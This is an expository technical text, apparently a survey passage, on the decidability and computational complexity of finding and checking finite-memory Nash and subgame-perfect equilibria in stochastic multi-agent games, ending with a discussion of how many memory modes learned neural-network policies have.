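Ummels and Wojtczak add to the game a third counter, which must go up by one in every round, and four more watchers. They also let agent 0 win when the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the third counter takes infinitely many values, so agent 0 can't keep track of it with finite memory. If the machine halts after T steps, the agents only need to remember a run of length T, which takes finitely many modes. An algorithm that decides whether a finite-memory equilibrium exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

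This also shows that no algorithm can calculate how many modes are enough. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every game, a number k such that if a suitable finite-memory equilibrium exists, one exists with at most k modes per agent. We could then decide whether the machine halts by checking every deterministic policy with at most k modes per agent. Deterministic policies are enough because the equilibrium in the proof is deterministic. The number of modes needed is finite in every game that has such an equilibrium, but it grows faster than any computable function of the game's size.

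There is still a procedure that finds a deterministic finite-memory equilibrium whenever a suitable one exists:

1. List all deterministic profiles with one mode per agent, then all those with at most two modes, and so on.
2. For each profile, calculate every agent's payoff and test whether it meets the condition.
3. If it does, run the finite-memory check, and stop if the profile is an equilibrium.

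There are finitely many profiles of each size, so the procedure eventually reaches every profile. If no suitable equilibrium exists, it runs forever, and no general method can distinguish this case from a search that has not yet gone far enough. Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, classifies the problem as undecidable but semi-decidable, and proves the same for subgame-perfect equilibria.

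Even successful searches can be very long. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a deterministic machine like tit-for-tat needs an action for each mode and a next mode for each of the other agent's two actions. With a fixed starting mode, there are 2ᵏ × k²ᵏ ways to fill in a table with k modes:

| Modes | Tables for one agent | Pairs of tables for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 5,832 | about 34 million |
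| 4 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

Many of these tables describe the same behaviour, but removing duplicates doesn't change the fact that the search has no last size.

Randomised policies can't be listed like this, because there are infinitely many probabilities to choose from even with one mode. But an algorithm can decide whether a suitable randomised equilibrium exists for any fixed number of modes, so it can try one mode, then two, and so on. The randomised finite-memory problem is therefore semi-decidable too.

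### A given profile can still be checked

None of these theorems shows that checking a given finite-memory profile is undecidable when everyone can see the state. The enumeration procedure depends on this check to identify equilibria. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that constrained existence is undecidable for policies with finite memory of any size, while Hyland and colleagues prove that their Membership problem is decidable for the same class.

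The two problems have different inputs. In the counter-machine games, agent 0's policy stores the machine's run. Finding an equilibrium means determining whether some policy can continue this run for as long as necessary. Checking starts with a given policy that has a fixed number of modes, so the only question is whether any agent can gain by deviating from it.

We can see this in the game for the machine that adds one forever. Suppose someone proposes a finite-memory profile in which agent 0 counts correctly up to K and then makes K trips round the loop in every later round, while the watchers always stay. Agent 0 still wins with probability 1. But from round K onwards c and c′ are both 1/2ᴷ, so

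p = ¼ + 1/(16 × 2ᴷ).

The watcher A on duty then wins with probability 4p/3, which is 1/3 + 1/(12 × 2ᴷ), and B's chance is below 1/6 by the same small amount. B therefore gains by leaving in round K. The play reaches that round with probability 1/2ᴷ, so B's gain over the whole game is

1/(12 × 4ᴷ).

No other deviation gains more than this one, which gains about 0.00008 when K = 5. The exact check finds this deviation and returns "no", as it does for every finite-memory profile of this game in which agent 0 wins with probability 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the check returns "yes" for K = 5.

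The undecidability proof also fails with a tolerance ε, because a watcher who leaves in round n can gain at most 1/2ⁿ over the whole game. Once n is large enough, agent 0 can miscount without giving anyone a gain above ε, so the agents no longer have to follow the machine's run. The proof therefore leaves open whether an algorithm can decide constrained existence for ε-Nash equilibria.

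## How does a memory bound fixed in advance restore decidability?

A search for finite-memory equilibria may never end, because it can always move on to policies with one more mode. If we fix a number k in advance and ask only about policies with at most k modes, an algorithm can always find the answer. This is easy to see for deterministic policies, because only finitely many have at most k modes, so the algorithm can run the finite-memory check on every profile.

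An algorithm can't list all randomised policies, so it must instead translate the question into a statement about real numbers, as Bose and colleagues do for games with hidden states.

### Policies as lists of numbers

A policy with k modes is a finite list of numbers. For each state and mode, the list contains the probability of each action, so 10 states, three modes and two actions give 60 probabilities. Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, and those for the same state and mode must add up to 1. For each possible change of mode, the list also has an entry m, which is 1 if the policy makes that change and 0 otherwise. The equation m² = m allows only these two values.

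The payoffs satisfy equations that use only addition and multiplication. Write x for a state together with everyone's modes, and π(a | x) for the probability that the agents choose the combination of actions a, which is a product of their separate probabilities. An agent's discounted payoff v(x) then satisfies

v(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · [ r(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · v(x′) ].

For a given profile, these equations are linear. Here the probabilities are unknown too, so unknowns multiply one another and the equations are polynomial.

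Similar equations hold when an agent wants to reach a goal, but they don't always determine the payoff. Suppose a policy stays in a non-goal state x forever. The equation is then v(x) = v(x), which every number satisfies, although the true probability of reaching the goal is 0. Gerlach and colleagues solve this by giving each state a number d(x), which works like a distance to the goal. If v(x) is positive, some possible next state must be a goal state or have a smaller d. A non-goal state that leads only to itself can't meet this condition, so its v(x) has to be 0.

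The statement must also express that no agent can gain by deviating. A second list of numbers represents the deviating agent's new policy, and for all values of that list, the agent's new payoff must be at most its old one.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 earns 1 if the sides match, and agent 2 earns 1 if they differ. Suppose they repeat this game forever with memoryless policies, so that in every round agent 1 shows heads with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's expected normalised discounted sum is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and agent 2's is 1 minus that amount.

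An equilibrium exists if there are p and q between 0 and 1 such that, for all p′ and q′ between 0 and 1,

p′q + (1 − p′)(1 − q) ≤ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and
p(1 − q′) + (1 − p)q′ ≤ p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Rearranging gives

(p′ − p)(2q − 1) ≤ 0 and (q′ − q)(1 − 2p) ≤ 0.

We can now remove p′ and q′. If q is above 1/2, the left-hand inequality holds for every p′ only if p = 1. If q is below 1/2, it requires p = 0. Similarly, the right-hand inequality requires q = 0 if p is above 1/2, and q = 1 if p is below 1/2.

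If q is above 1/2, then p = 1, which requires q = 0. If q is below 1/2, then p = 0, which requires q = 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2. Then p must also be 1/2, because any other p would force q to be 0 or 1.

The same method answers questions about constrained existence. To ask whether agent 1 can earn at least 0.6 in a memoryless equilibrium, we add the condition pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 0.6. At p = q = 1/2 the left side is 0.5, so the answer is no.

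### Why real numbers make the difference

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". The algorithm replaces each "for all" or "there is" with an equivalent condition on the remaining variables. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once no variables remain, the algorithm only has to compare particular numbers.

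No algorithm can do the same for statements about whole numbers, because polynomials over whole numbers can describe the run of any computer program. This is why k has to be fixed. For a given k, the statement has a fixed number of real variables. The question of whether an equilibrium exists with some finite number of modes also ranges over k, a whole number that determines the statement's length, so no single statement about real numbers covers every k.

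### When deviations have no memory limit

The second list limits deviations to k modes, but there is a way to cover all deviations without it. Take a memoryless profile in a turn-based game where agents earn between 0 and 1 in final states, and nothing if play never ends. For each agent i and state s, add a number wᵢ(s) ≥ 0 with these properties:

- In a final state, wᵢ(s) is agent i's payoff there.
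- If agent i moves in s, then wᵢ(s) is at least wᵢ(s′) for every state s′ it can choose.
- If another agent or chance moves in s, then wᵢ(s) is the average of wᵢ over the next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- In the starting state, wᵢ is at most what agent i earns by keeping its policy.

The expected value of wᵢ never rises during play, no matter how agent i deviates. Therefore, no deviation can earn more than the value of wᵢ in the starting state, however much memory it uses.

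Asadi, Brice and colleagues give a similar system in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, with polynomials of degree at most 2. As printed, their inequalities apply in every state to what each agent earns by keeping its policy, which would exclude equilibria that rest on threats an agent wouldn't want to carry out. Using separate numbers wᵢ avoids this without raising the degree.

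The resulting statement needs only "there is" quantifiers. Problems that translate efficiently into such statements form the class ∃R, which lies between NP and PSPACE. *Existential Theory of the Reals Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Sølvsten, 2020) proves that constrained existence is ∃R-complete for memoryless equilibria. A general method for this problem can therefore solve any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

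Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, study games without chance in which agents move simultaneously and maximise long-run averages. They also allow deviations to use any amount of memory. Their results for constrained existence are:

| Policies in the equilibrium | Bounded memory | Any memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
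| Randomised | decidable, in PSPACE | undecidable |

In these games, the bound is needed for decidability only if policies may randomise. In games with chance, deterministic policies need it too.

### HyperSt², a logic for comparing policies

Gerlach and colleagues apply the same translation to HyperSt², a whole language of questions about turn-based stochastic games. HyperSt² is a hyperlogic, so its formulas can compare several plays of the same game, whereas temporal logics such as LTL describe one play at a time. Optimality involves such a comparison, between what happens under one policy and what would happen under another.

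A HyperSt² formula first names some plays and their starting states. It can then require a property to hold for some choice of policies by certain agents, or for every choice, and it specifies which plays use those policies. Finally, it can add, multiply and compare probabilities from different plays.

For two agents with goals T₁ and T₂, the formula for a Nash equilibrium reads as follows in words:

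Let x and y be plays that start in the initial state. The agents have policies, which they use in both plays, such that:

- whatever policy agent 1 switches to in y, the probability that x reaches T₁ is at least the probability that y reaches T₁; and
- whatever policy agent 2 switches to in y, the probability that x reaches T₂ is at least the probability that y reaches T₂.

Each switch applies only within its own line, so agent 1 follows its original policy again when agent 2 deviates. The preprint's formula has a typo in one superscript, so it compares agent 1's chance of reaching T₁ in x with the chance of reaching T₂ in y. The explanation beside it gives the correct condition.

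Gerlach and colleagues also give a formula for an optimal policy of agent 1. Because agent 2's policy comes last in this formula, agent 1's policy must do at least as well as any alternative against every policy of agent 2. In an equilibrium, it needs to do so only against the policy agent 2 actually uses.

The model-checking problem is to decide whether a given formula is true of a given game. Its difficulty depends on which policies the formula ranges over:

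| Policies | Model checking for HyperSt² |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | undecidable |
| At most k modes, possibly randomised | decidable |
| Memoryless and deterministic | in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard |
| Memoryless and deterministic, with a fixed number of plays in the formula | PSPACE-complete |

For policies with k modes, the translation to real numbers tracks all the plays at once. With 10 states and three modes, each play has 30 combinations of state and mode. The equilibrium formula compares two plays, so the translation has to track 30² = 900 joint combinations. Memoryless deterministic policies don't require real numbers. If each of the 10 states has two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles, and an algorithm can test them all.

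The chosen restriction applies to every policy in the formula, including the deviations. So if the formula is true for memoryless policies, this means only that some memoryless profile is stable against memoryless deviations.

### Decidable questions in an undecidable logic

HyperSt² is undecidable even with only one agent, so the undecidability doesn't come from equilibria. Gerlach and colleagues derive it from a 2006 result by Brázdil and co-workers about one-player games with branching-time goals. An LTL goal is true or false of a single play, while a branching-time goal can also concern what might happen next at each point. For example, an agent may want to be certain of reaching a state from which the probability of later reaching A is exactly 1/2. No algorithm can always decide whether the agent has a policy that achieves a given branching-time goal. HyperSt² can express all these questions,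 so no algorithm can decide all its formulas.

The problem remains undecidable if the agent's policy must be deterministic and have finite memory, as Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019). As before, it becomes decidable if the policy can have at most k modes, with k fixed in advance.

A particular formula can still be easy to decide. The equilibrium formula is an extreme example because the answer is always "yes" in finite turn-based games whose states reveal the agents' choices.

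When every agent sees the state, an algorithm can always decide whether a given finite-memory profile is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem about HyperSt² is therefore not evidence that equilibrium checking is undecidable.

### Probabilistic Strategy Logic

Probabilistic Strategy Logic could already express Nash equilibria in 2019, although Gerlach and colleagues describe HyperSt² as the first hyperlogic for stochastic games. Formulas in Probabilistic Strategy Logic use variables for policies and assign one to each agent, so they can express the definitions of a best response, a Nash equilibrium and an ε-Nash equilibrium almost word for word. With added bounds on payoffs, they can also express constrained existence.

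Probabilistic Strategy Logic allows simultaneous moves, so it can express the matching pennies example, while HyperSt² is limited to turn-based games. But HyperSt² can relate plays round by round. For example, a HyperSt² formula can refer to the probability that two plays are ever in a goal state at the same time. Probabilistic Strategy Logic can only compare probabilities that each concern one play.

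Aminof and colleagues also prove decidability for memoryless policies by translating formulas into real arithmetic. Their algorithm's memory use grows exponentially with the size of the game and triple-exponentially with the length of the formula. For a simpler fragment of the logic, which still includes the equilibrium formula for goals such as reaching a state, memory use grows exponentially with both.

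They then show how to translate in the other direction, even with a single agent. Every real number r equals 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ for some r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1/2, so two action probabilities can represent it. For example, 3 is 6 − 3, which corresponds to probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3. A fast algorithm for model checking would therefore give a fast algorithm for real arithmetic.

This method also handles hidden states. If an agent can't distinguish two states, the translation requires its policy to use the same probabilities in both. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) studies a narrower logic for such systems, whose formulas state that a group of agents can achieve a goal with a given probability. The paper proves that model checking this logic is in EXPTIME if the group uses memoryless randomised policies.

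### Approximate memoryless equilibria

An exact equilibrium may require extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues construct a turn-based game with five agents in which one agent must randomise between two branches. It is willing to do so only if they are worth the same to it, and this forces a probability αᵢ to equal the square of the previous one. Starting from 1/2, the probabilities are

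1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536, …

After 10 squarings, the probability is 1/2¹⁰²⁴. Written as an ordinary binary fraction, it has 1,024 digits after the point, and each further squaring doubles the length.

They therefore look for ε-Nash equilibria instead, and their algorithm relies on a promise about its input. One of two things must be true:

- some exact memoryless equilibrium meets the given bounds on payoffs; or
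- no memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium meets them, even if every bound is relaxed by ε.

Suppose agent 1 should earn at least 0.8, and ε is 0.01. The algorithm must answer "yes" if agent 1 earns 0.8 or more in some exact equilibrium, and "no" if agent 1 earns less than 0.79 in every 0.01-Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, it may give either answer.

The algorithm guesses a profile and then checks it. It can write tiny probabilities in floating-point form, as a number times a power of 2. For example, the exponent in 1/2¹⁰²⁴ takes only 11 binary digits. Rounding each probability by a small percentage changes the payoffs very little, so a rounded version of an exact equilibrium is still an ε-Nash equilibrium. To check the guess, the algorithm computes whether any agent could gain too much by deviating in the MDP it faces. Since the other agents are memoryless, it only has to consider memoryless deviations.

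This puts the approximate problem in NP^NP, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve if it can also get instant answers to other NP problems. In the corresponding search problem, the algorithm also returns a suitable ε-Nash equilibrium. The exact problem is ∃R-complete. Both NP^NP and ∃R lie between NP and PSPACE, so this doesn't prove that the approximate problem is easier. However, an algorithm for the approximate problem can work with short descriptions of policies and solve MDPs, whereas the exact problem requires a general method for polynomial systems.

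Asadi and colleagues prove that the approximate problem is NP-hard even with two agents. They conjecture that ε-Nash equilibria never need probabilities too small to write as fractions of reasonable length. If so, the problem is in NP. Their five-agent game is consistent with this, because replacing its smallest probabilities with 0 creates a gain of less than ε.

### What the bound changes

When the search is bounded, whether an equilibrium exists can stop being a trivial question, because a game may have none within the bound. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, give an example without chance in which six agents stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Every second agent wants the token to leave its neighbourhood, which is itself and the agents on either side, while the other three want it to stay in theirs. No deterministic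 memoryless profile is an equilibrium from every starting position, but a randomised one is.

A "no" for one value of k doesn't rule out equilibria with more modes. In the counter-machine game whose desired outcome requires infinite memory, the answer is "no" for every k.

Limiting deviations to k modes sometimes makes no difference to which profiles are stable. Suppose two agents have at most k modes each, can follow each other's modes, and maximise either discounted rewards or the probability of reaching a goal. Each agent then has a best response with at most k modes, so a profile that is stable against k-mode deviations is stable against all deviations. This can fail for more complicated goals, as with the agent that wants to visit both A and B.

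With three agents, a best response may need k² modes. Suppose everyone sees two rolls of a fair k-sided die. Agent 2 remembers the first roll and agent 3 the second, so each uses k modes. Agent 1 then guesses both numbers, and the other two announce what they remember. Agent 1 earns 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise, while the others always earn 0. If agent 1 has only k modes, it can distinguish at most k of the k² equally likely results, so it guesses both numbers correctly with probability at most 1/k.

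| Sides of the die (k) | Modes agent 1 needs to earn 1 | Most it can earn with k modes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.17 |

If agent 1 can instead take an exit worth 0.6 before the first roll, the policy of exiting passes the test against k-mode deviations for every k in the table. It fails against unlimited deviations because an agent that remembers both rolls earns 1.

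This gap disappears if the bound applies to the profile as a whole. When a HyperSt² formula quantifies over several agents' policies together, as the equilibrium formula does, those agents share one machine with at most k modes. For a two-sided die, the shared machine needs four modes to remember both rolls, so k must be at least 4. A deviating agent may then use four modes too, enough to guess both rolls correctly. If a formula quantifies over each agent's policy separately, each agent has its own k modes and the gap returns.

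## How much computation does the check take?

Whether the agents share one machine or each have their own also affects how much computation the check takes. With finite memory and a visible state, the check always finishes, because it only requires solving one finite MDP per agent. For discounted rewards, or for goals such as reaching a state, this takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP. But a short description of the policies can produce a very large MDP. Published results therefore range from polynomial time to 2EXPTIME, depending on how the input describes the policies, the agents' objectives and which deviations are allowed.

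### Joint and separate machines

We can write a profile as one joint machine that tracks the memory of all the agents, or as a separate machine for each agent. Ten agents with ten modes each need only 100 modes in separate machines, but a joint machine may need one mode for every combination, or 10¹⁰. To check one agent, we still have to combine the modes of the other nine, which gives 10⁹ combinations.

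The check takes the same amount of computation in both cases. That amount is polynomial in the size of the joint machine, but it can be exponential in the number of agents when measured against the size of the separate machines.

The description of the game can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. If *n* agents move simultaneously and each has two actions, a full transition table needs an entry for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. That is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of this table is still exponential in the number of agents. Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid this by letting at most *b* agents act in any one state, where *b* is a constant.

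Brice and colleagues use a joint machine in turn-based games without chance. Each position in their deviation game records the deviating agent and two state-mode pairs, the first for the play that follows the profile and the second for the play that departs from it. With 10 states, three joint modes and two agents, there are at most 30 × 30 × 2 = 1,800 positions. For long-run averages, the algorithm subtracts the deviating agent's reward in the first play from its reward in the second at every step. The profile is not a Nash equilibrium exactly when the deviation game contains a reachable cycle on which these differences add up to more than zero. A standard shortest-path method finds such a cycle in polynomial time.

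The check also takes polynomial time for discounted sums, for reaching a target as early as possible, and for parity goals. In a parity goal, each state has a number, and the smallest number that recurs forever must be even.

Brice gives a short proof that the check takes polynomial time for energy games, in which an agent wins if a running total, such as the fuel in a tank, never falls below zero. An agent can gain by deviating only if it loses under the profile and could win with a different policy. The joint machine produces a single play that eventually repeats, so the algorithm can easily identify the losers. For each loser, it fixes the other agents' policies and looks for a play on which the loser's total stays at zero or above. Both steps take polynomial time.

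### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Brice describes a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. Suppose the drivers agree to take turns, and that if anyone goes out of turn, all the others will stop for good. Nobody gains by going out of turn, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a driver did go out of turn, the others would have to give up their own journeys to punish them.

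Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. Let σ|h denote the part of the profile σ that remains after a history h. The profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if σ|h is a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game for every possible history h, including histories that σ never produces. The possible histories include the empty history at the start of the game, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

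Rajasekaran and Vardi found that checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete in games with chance that last a fixed number of rounds F. Each agent in these games has its own machine and wants to reach one of its goal states before time runs out. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a stronger property, is in PSPACE for the same games. The stronger property is therefore easier to check in the worst case, unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are the same class.

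### Why the stronger property can be easier

Suppose an agent reaches its goal by entering a 20-digit binary code, and the game ends at the first wrong digit. Its policy enters the wrong digit every time. Judged from the start of the game, correcting any one digit gains nothing because the agent has to get all 20 right, so a Nash check has to find all 20 changes together.

A subgame-perfect check can start from the history in which the agent has already entered 19 correct digits. Changing only the policy's next action then wins, so the profile fails the check.

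Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that if a profile isn't subgame-perfect, some agent can gain by changing its action in a single round. That round is the latest one in which the agent's policy does worse than it could. The policy is already optimal from the next round on, so no other action needs to change.

The algorithm therefore guesses a history, one state at a time, and a single change of action. It then compares the agent's chance of reaching its goal with and without the change. To calculate these chances, it solves a system of linear equations that may be exponentially large, working out each coefficient when it needs it instead of storing the whole system. Some methods for solving linear equations need memory that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the system's size. For 2¹⁰⁰ equations, that is on the order of 100² = 10,000. The resulting probabilities can have exponentially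 many digits, so the algorithm compares them one digit at a time.

This shortcut fails for Nash equilibria because a mistake after some history matters only if the agent could gain by reaching that history. Suppose entering the correct code wins with probability 0.5, but the agent's policy takes an exit that wins with probability 0.6. If the policy would enter wrong digits after declining the exit, the profile isn't subgame-perfect. It can still be a Nash equilibrium, because taking the exit is better for the agent than entering even the correct code.

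Checking for a Nash equilibrium requires knowing the most the agent can earn from the start. Rajasekaran and Vardi's algorithm writes out the whole MDP, with one copy of every state and joint mode for each round, and solves it backwards from the last round. The number of rounds, F, adds another exponential factor because the input gives it in binary. For example, a million rounds take only 20 binary digits to write, but the algorithm must then make a million copies of every state and joint mode.

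Working backwards from the last round also constructs a subgame-perfect equilibrium in exponential time. So in these games, checking a proposed Nash equilibrium is no easier in the worst case than computing an equilibrium from scratch.

The subgame-perfect check can also be harder than the Nash check. In energy games with a joint machine, the Nash check takes polynomial time, but Brice and colleagues prove that the subgame-perfect check is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP are those for which every "no" answer has a short proof. The subgame-perfect check is hard because different histories can lead to the same state and mode with different amounts of energy, and a policy may be optimal for one amount and a mistake for another. Twenty optional rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288 allow more than a million different totals. The Nash check starts from a single known total. For the other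 four kinds of goal that Brice and colleagues study, both checks take polynomial time.

### Using agents as computer memory

The lower bounds for separate machines come from profiles that simulate a computer, with each agent storing one small piece of the computer's memory. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, give a simple version for turn-based games without chance. An automaton represents each agent's preferences by reading two plays side by side and accepting if the agent prefers the second. Such automata can express many preferences, including reaching a target sooner or pursuing several goals in order of importance, but not preferences over long-run averages in general.

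They prove that the Nash check is PSPACE-complete when each agent has its own machine. The hardness proof starts with a program that may use only *n* memory cells, and constructs a game with *n* + 1 agents:

- Each of the first *n* agents looks after one cell. Its current mode is the symbol in that cell.
- The state of the game records the program's current instruction and which cell it is reading. The agent in charge of that cell makes the next move, which carries out one step of the program, and updates its mode if the symbol changes.
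- The last agent decides at the start whether to run the program or end the game. It wants the program to accept, but its given policy is to end the game.

The other agents have no preferences, so only the last agent could gain by deviating. The profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the program doesn't accept. If the program's memory has 100 cells, each holding one of two symbols, 100 two-mode machines can store any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible memory contents, although the input lists only 200 modes. Deciding whether such a program accepts is PSPACE-complete, so checking whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard.

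The check is no harder than that. If nothing is random, a deviation produces a single play, which an algorithm can guess step by step. The algorithm has to store only its current position, the position where the play starts to repeat, and a few counters. For ten agents with ten modes each, the current joint mode fits in ten decimal digits.

Chance makes the problem harder because a deviation must then work for many possible random outcomes. Rajasekaran and Vardi use this to simulate an alternating Turing machine, a more powerful kind of program. At some steps, such a program accepts if either of two continuations accepts, and at others only if both do. In the game, the last agent chooses the continuation at the "either" steps, and a fair coin flip determines it at the "both" steps. The last agent can win with probability 1 exactly when the program accepts.

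In the given profile, the last agent takes an exit that wins with probability 1 − 0.25^(F−1). If the program doesn't accept, running it wins with probability at most 1 − 0.5^(F−1), which is lower. Taking the exit is a best response exactly when the program doesn't accept. Deciding whether an alternating program with *n* cells accepts is EXPTIME-complete, so the Nash check is EXPTIME-hard, even if only one agent moves at a time.

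The possible gain in this proof is extremely small, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for F = 50. The proof therefore doesn't show that a check with a tolerance of, say, 0.01 is equally hard.

### The cost of temporal-logic goals

Hyland and colleagues study games that involve chance and go on forever, in which each agent has an LTL goal and its own deterministic machine. They prove that the check is PSPACE-complete for memoryless policies and 2EXPTIME-complete for finite-memory policies in general.

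For memoryless policies, the check is PSPACE-hard even with one agent. In the hardness proof, the agent chooses once between entering a random process and moving to a state where its goal formula is certain to come true. Entering the process is an equilibrium exactly when the process makes the formula true with probability 1, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes from computing the agent's payoff, before the algorithm considers any complicated deviation.

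An algorithm can check a memoryless profile against memoryless deviations by trying the deviations one by one, reusing the same memory each time. Once the algorithm has fixed a deviation, the agent has no decisions left, and calculating the probability of an LTL formula takes only polynomial space.

If the deviating agent's memory is unlimited, the algorithm needs a deterministic automaton to track progress towards the goal, and this automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, suppose the play shows a series of *n*-digit binary codes, followed by a final code, and the goal is that the final code has appeared before. An LTL formula of length roughly n² can express this. But a deterministic automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have appeared, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible sets:

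| Digits in each code | Possible codes | Sets the automaton must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the goal. Separate machines can make the MDP exponentially large, but the problem is still in 2EXPTIME.

Simpler goals can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the related problem of deciding what is true in a game's equilibria when no profile is given. The main versions of this problem are 2EXPTIME-complete with LTL goals. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if certain things keep happening, certain other things will keep happening too". With GR(1) goals, several versions need only polynomial space or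 even polynomial time.

### Comparing the results

All the games in this table have finitely many states, which every agent can see.

| Game | Goal | Machines | Property | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, no chance | parity, earliest arrival, discounted sum or long-run average | joint | Nash or subgame-perfect | polynomial time |
| Turn-based, no chance | energy | joint | Nash | polynomial time |
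| Turn-based, no chance | energy | joint | subgame-perfect | coNP-complete |
| Turn-based, no chance | preferences defined by automata | separate | Nash | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance, fixed number of rounds | reaching a goal state | separate | Nash | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chance, fixed number of rounds | reaching a goal state | separate | subgame-perfect | in PSPACE |
| Chance, endless | LTL | separate, memoryless | Nash, against memoryless deviations only | PSPACE-complete |
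| Chance, endless | LTL | separate, k-bounded | Nash, against k-bounded deviations only | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance, endless | LTL | separate, any finite memory | Nash | 2EXPTIME-complete |

In the memoryless and k-bounded rows, the memory limit applies to the deviations as well as the profile, so the question being decided differs from the one in the last row. For example, if the agent that wants to visit both A and B always visits A, it passes only the memoryless test.

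The checks in these rows take less computation because of the limit on deviations. In Hyland and colleagues' proof that the general check is 2EXPTIME-hard, the game has one agent, whose policy is to enter a dead end where its goal fails. This policy is an equilibrium exactly when no other policy has any chance of achieving the goal. The policy is memoryless, so checking even memoryless profiles is 2EXPTIME-hard if deviations may use any finite amount of memory.

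"k-bounded" also has an unusual meaning here. Hyland and colleagues allow up to |St|ᵏ modes, where |St| is the number of states in the game, so a game with 10 states and k = 2 allows 100 modes. Their algorithm has to guess a whole deviation, which fits into polynomial space if k is a constant. But they let k be part of the input, and |St|ᵏ grows exponentially with k, so their proof of the PSPACE bound works only for a fixed k.

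### What the bounds mean for a particular game

EXPTIME-complete and 2EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every input. The same is widely believed of PSPACE-complete and coNP-complete problems, but nobody has proved that PSPACE or coNP differs from P.

But these statements describe how the computation grows over a whole family of inputs, not how much is needed to check one particular game, which may not resemble the simulated computers in the hardness proofs. For example, the request-and-grant goal needs an automaton with only two states, although some other LTL formulas need doubly exponentially many.

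Similarly, a profile with separate machines may use only a few of its possible joint modes. Suppose a deviating agent faces ten others, each with a machine that counts rounds up to a limit and then starts again. If every limit is ten, all ten machines are always in the same mode, so only 10 of the 10¹⁰ joint modes ever occur. If the limits are the first ten prime numbers, from 2 to 29, the machines have only 129 modes in total but pass through all 6,469,693,230 combinations before repeating.

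A polynomial bound can make the check seem easier than it is. With a joint machine for the prime-number counters, the check is polynomial in the size of its input, but the input has more than six billion modes.

One can estimate the computation needed for a particular profile by building the MDP outwards from the starting state, adding only the combinations of states and modes that the deviating agent can reach. With the ten identical counters, the MDP has at most 10 times as many states as the game. With the prime-number counters, it can have more than six billion times as many, and the construction would probably run out of memory before the search for a best response began.

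## Do learned multi-agent policies fall within the decidable case?

An algorithm can always check a profile if the game is finite and known, the policies stay fixed and have finitely many modes, and the deviating agent can see the state and work out the others' modes. If the game has a last round, the conditions on memory and visibility aren't needed. Most learned policies are neural networks, which compute an output from an input using many stored numbers, called weights. Nobody writes down a network's modes during training, but we can count how many it could have.

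### Counting the modes

A feedforward network computes its output from its current input alone, so it has one mode, however many weights it has. We can write it as an ordinary memoryless policy by running it once on every state of the game, but the number of states can make this difficult. A Go board, for example, has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3³⁶¹ boards, or about 10¹⁷².

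Some agents give a feedforward network their last few observations. If the network receives four, the agent has to remember the three earlier ones. With 1,000 possible observations, that takes one billion modes, plus about a million for the opening rounds, when fewer observations have arrived. Zhu and Lin study fixed-length memories of this kind, so a deviating agent needs to remember no more rounds than its opponents do. But if each observation is a grey-scale image of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 shades, remembering three of them takes more than 10^50,000 modes.

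A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each round to the next. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A network with 256 values of 32 bits each therefore has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466.

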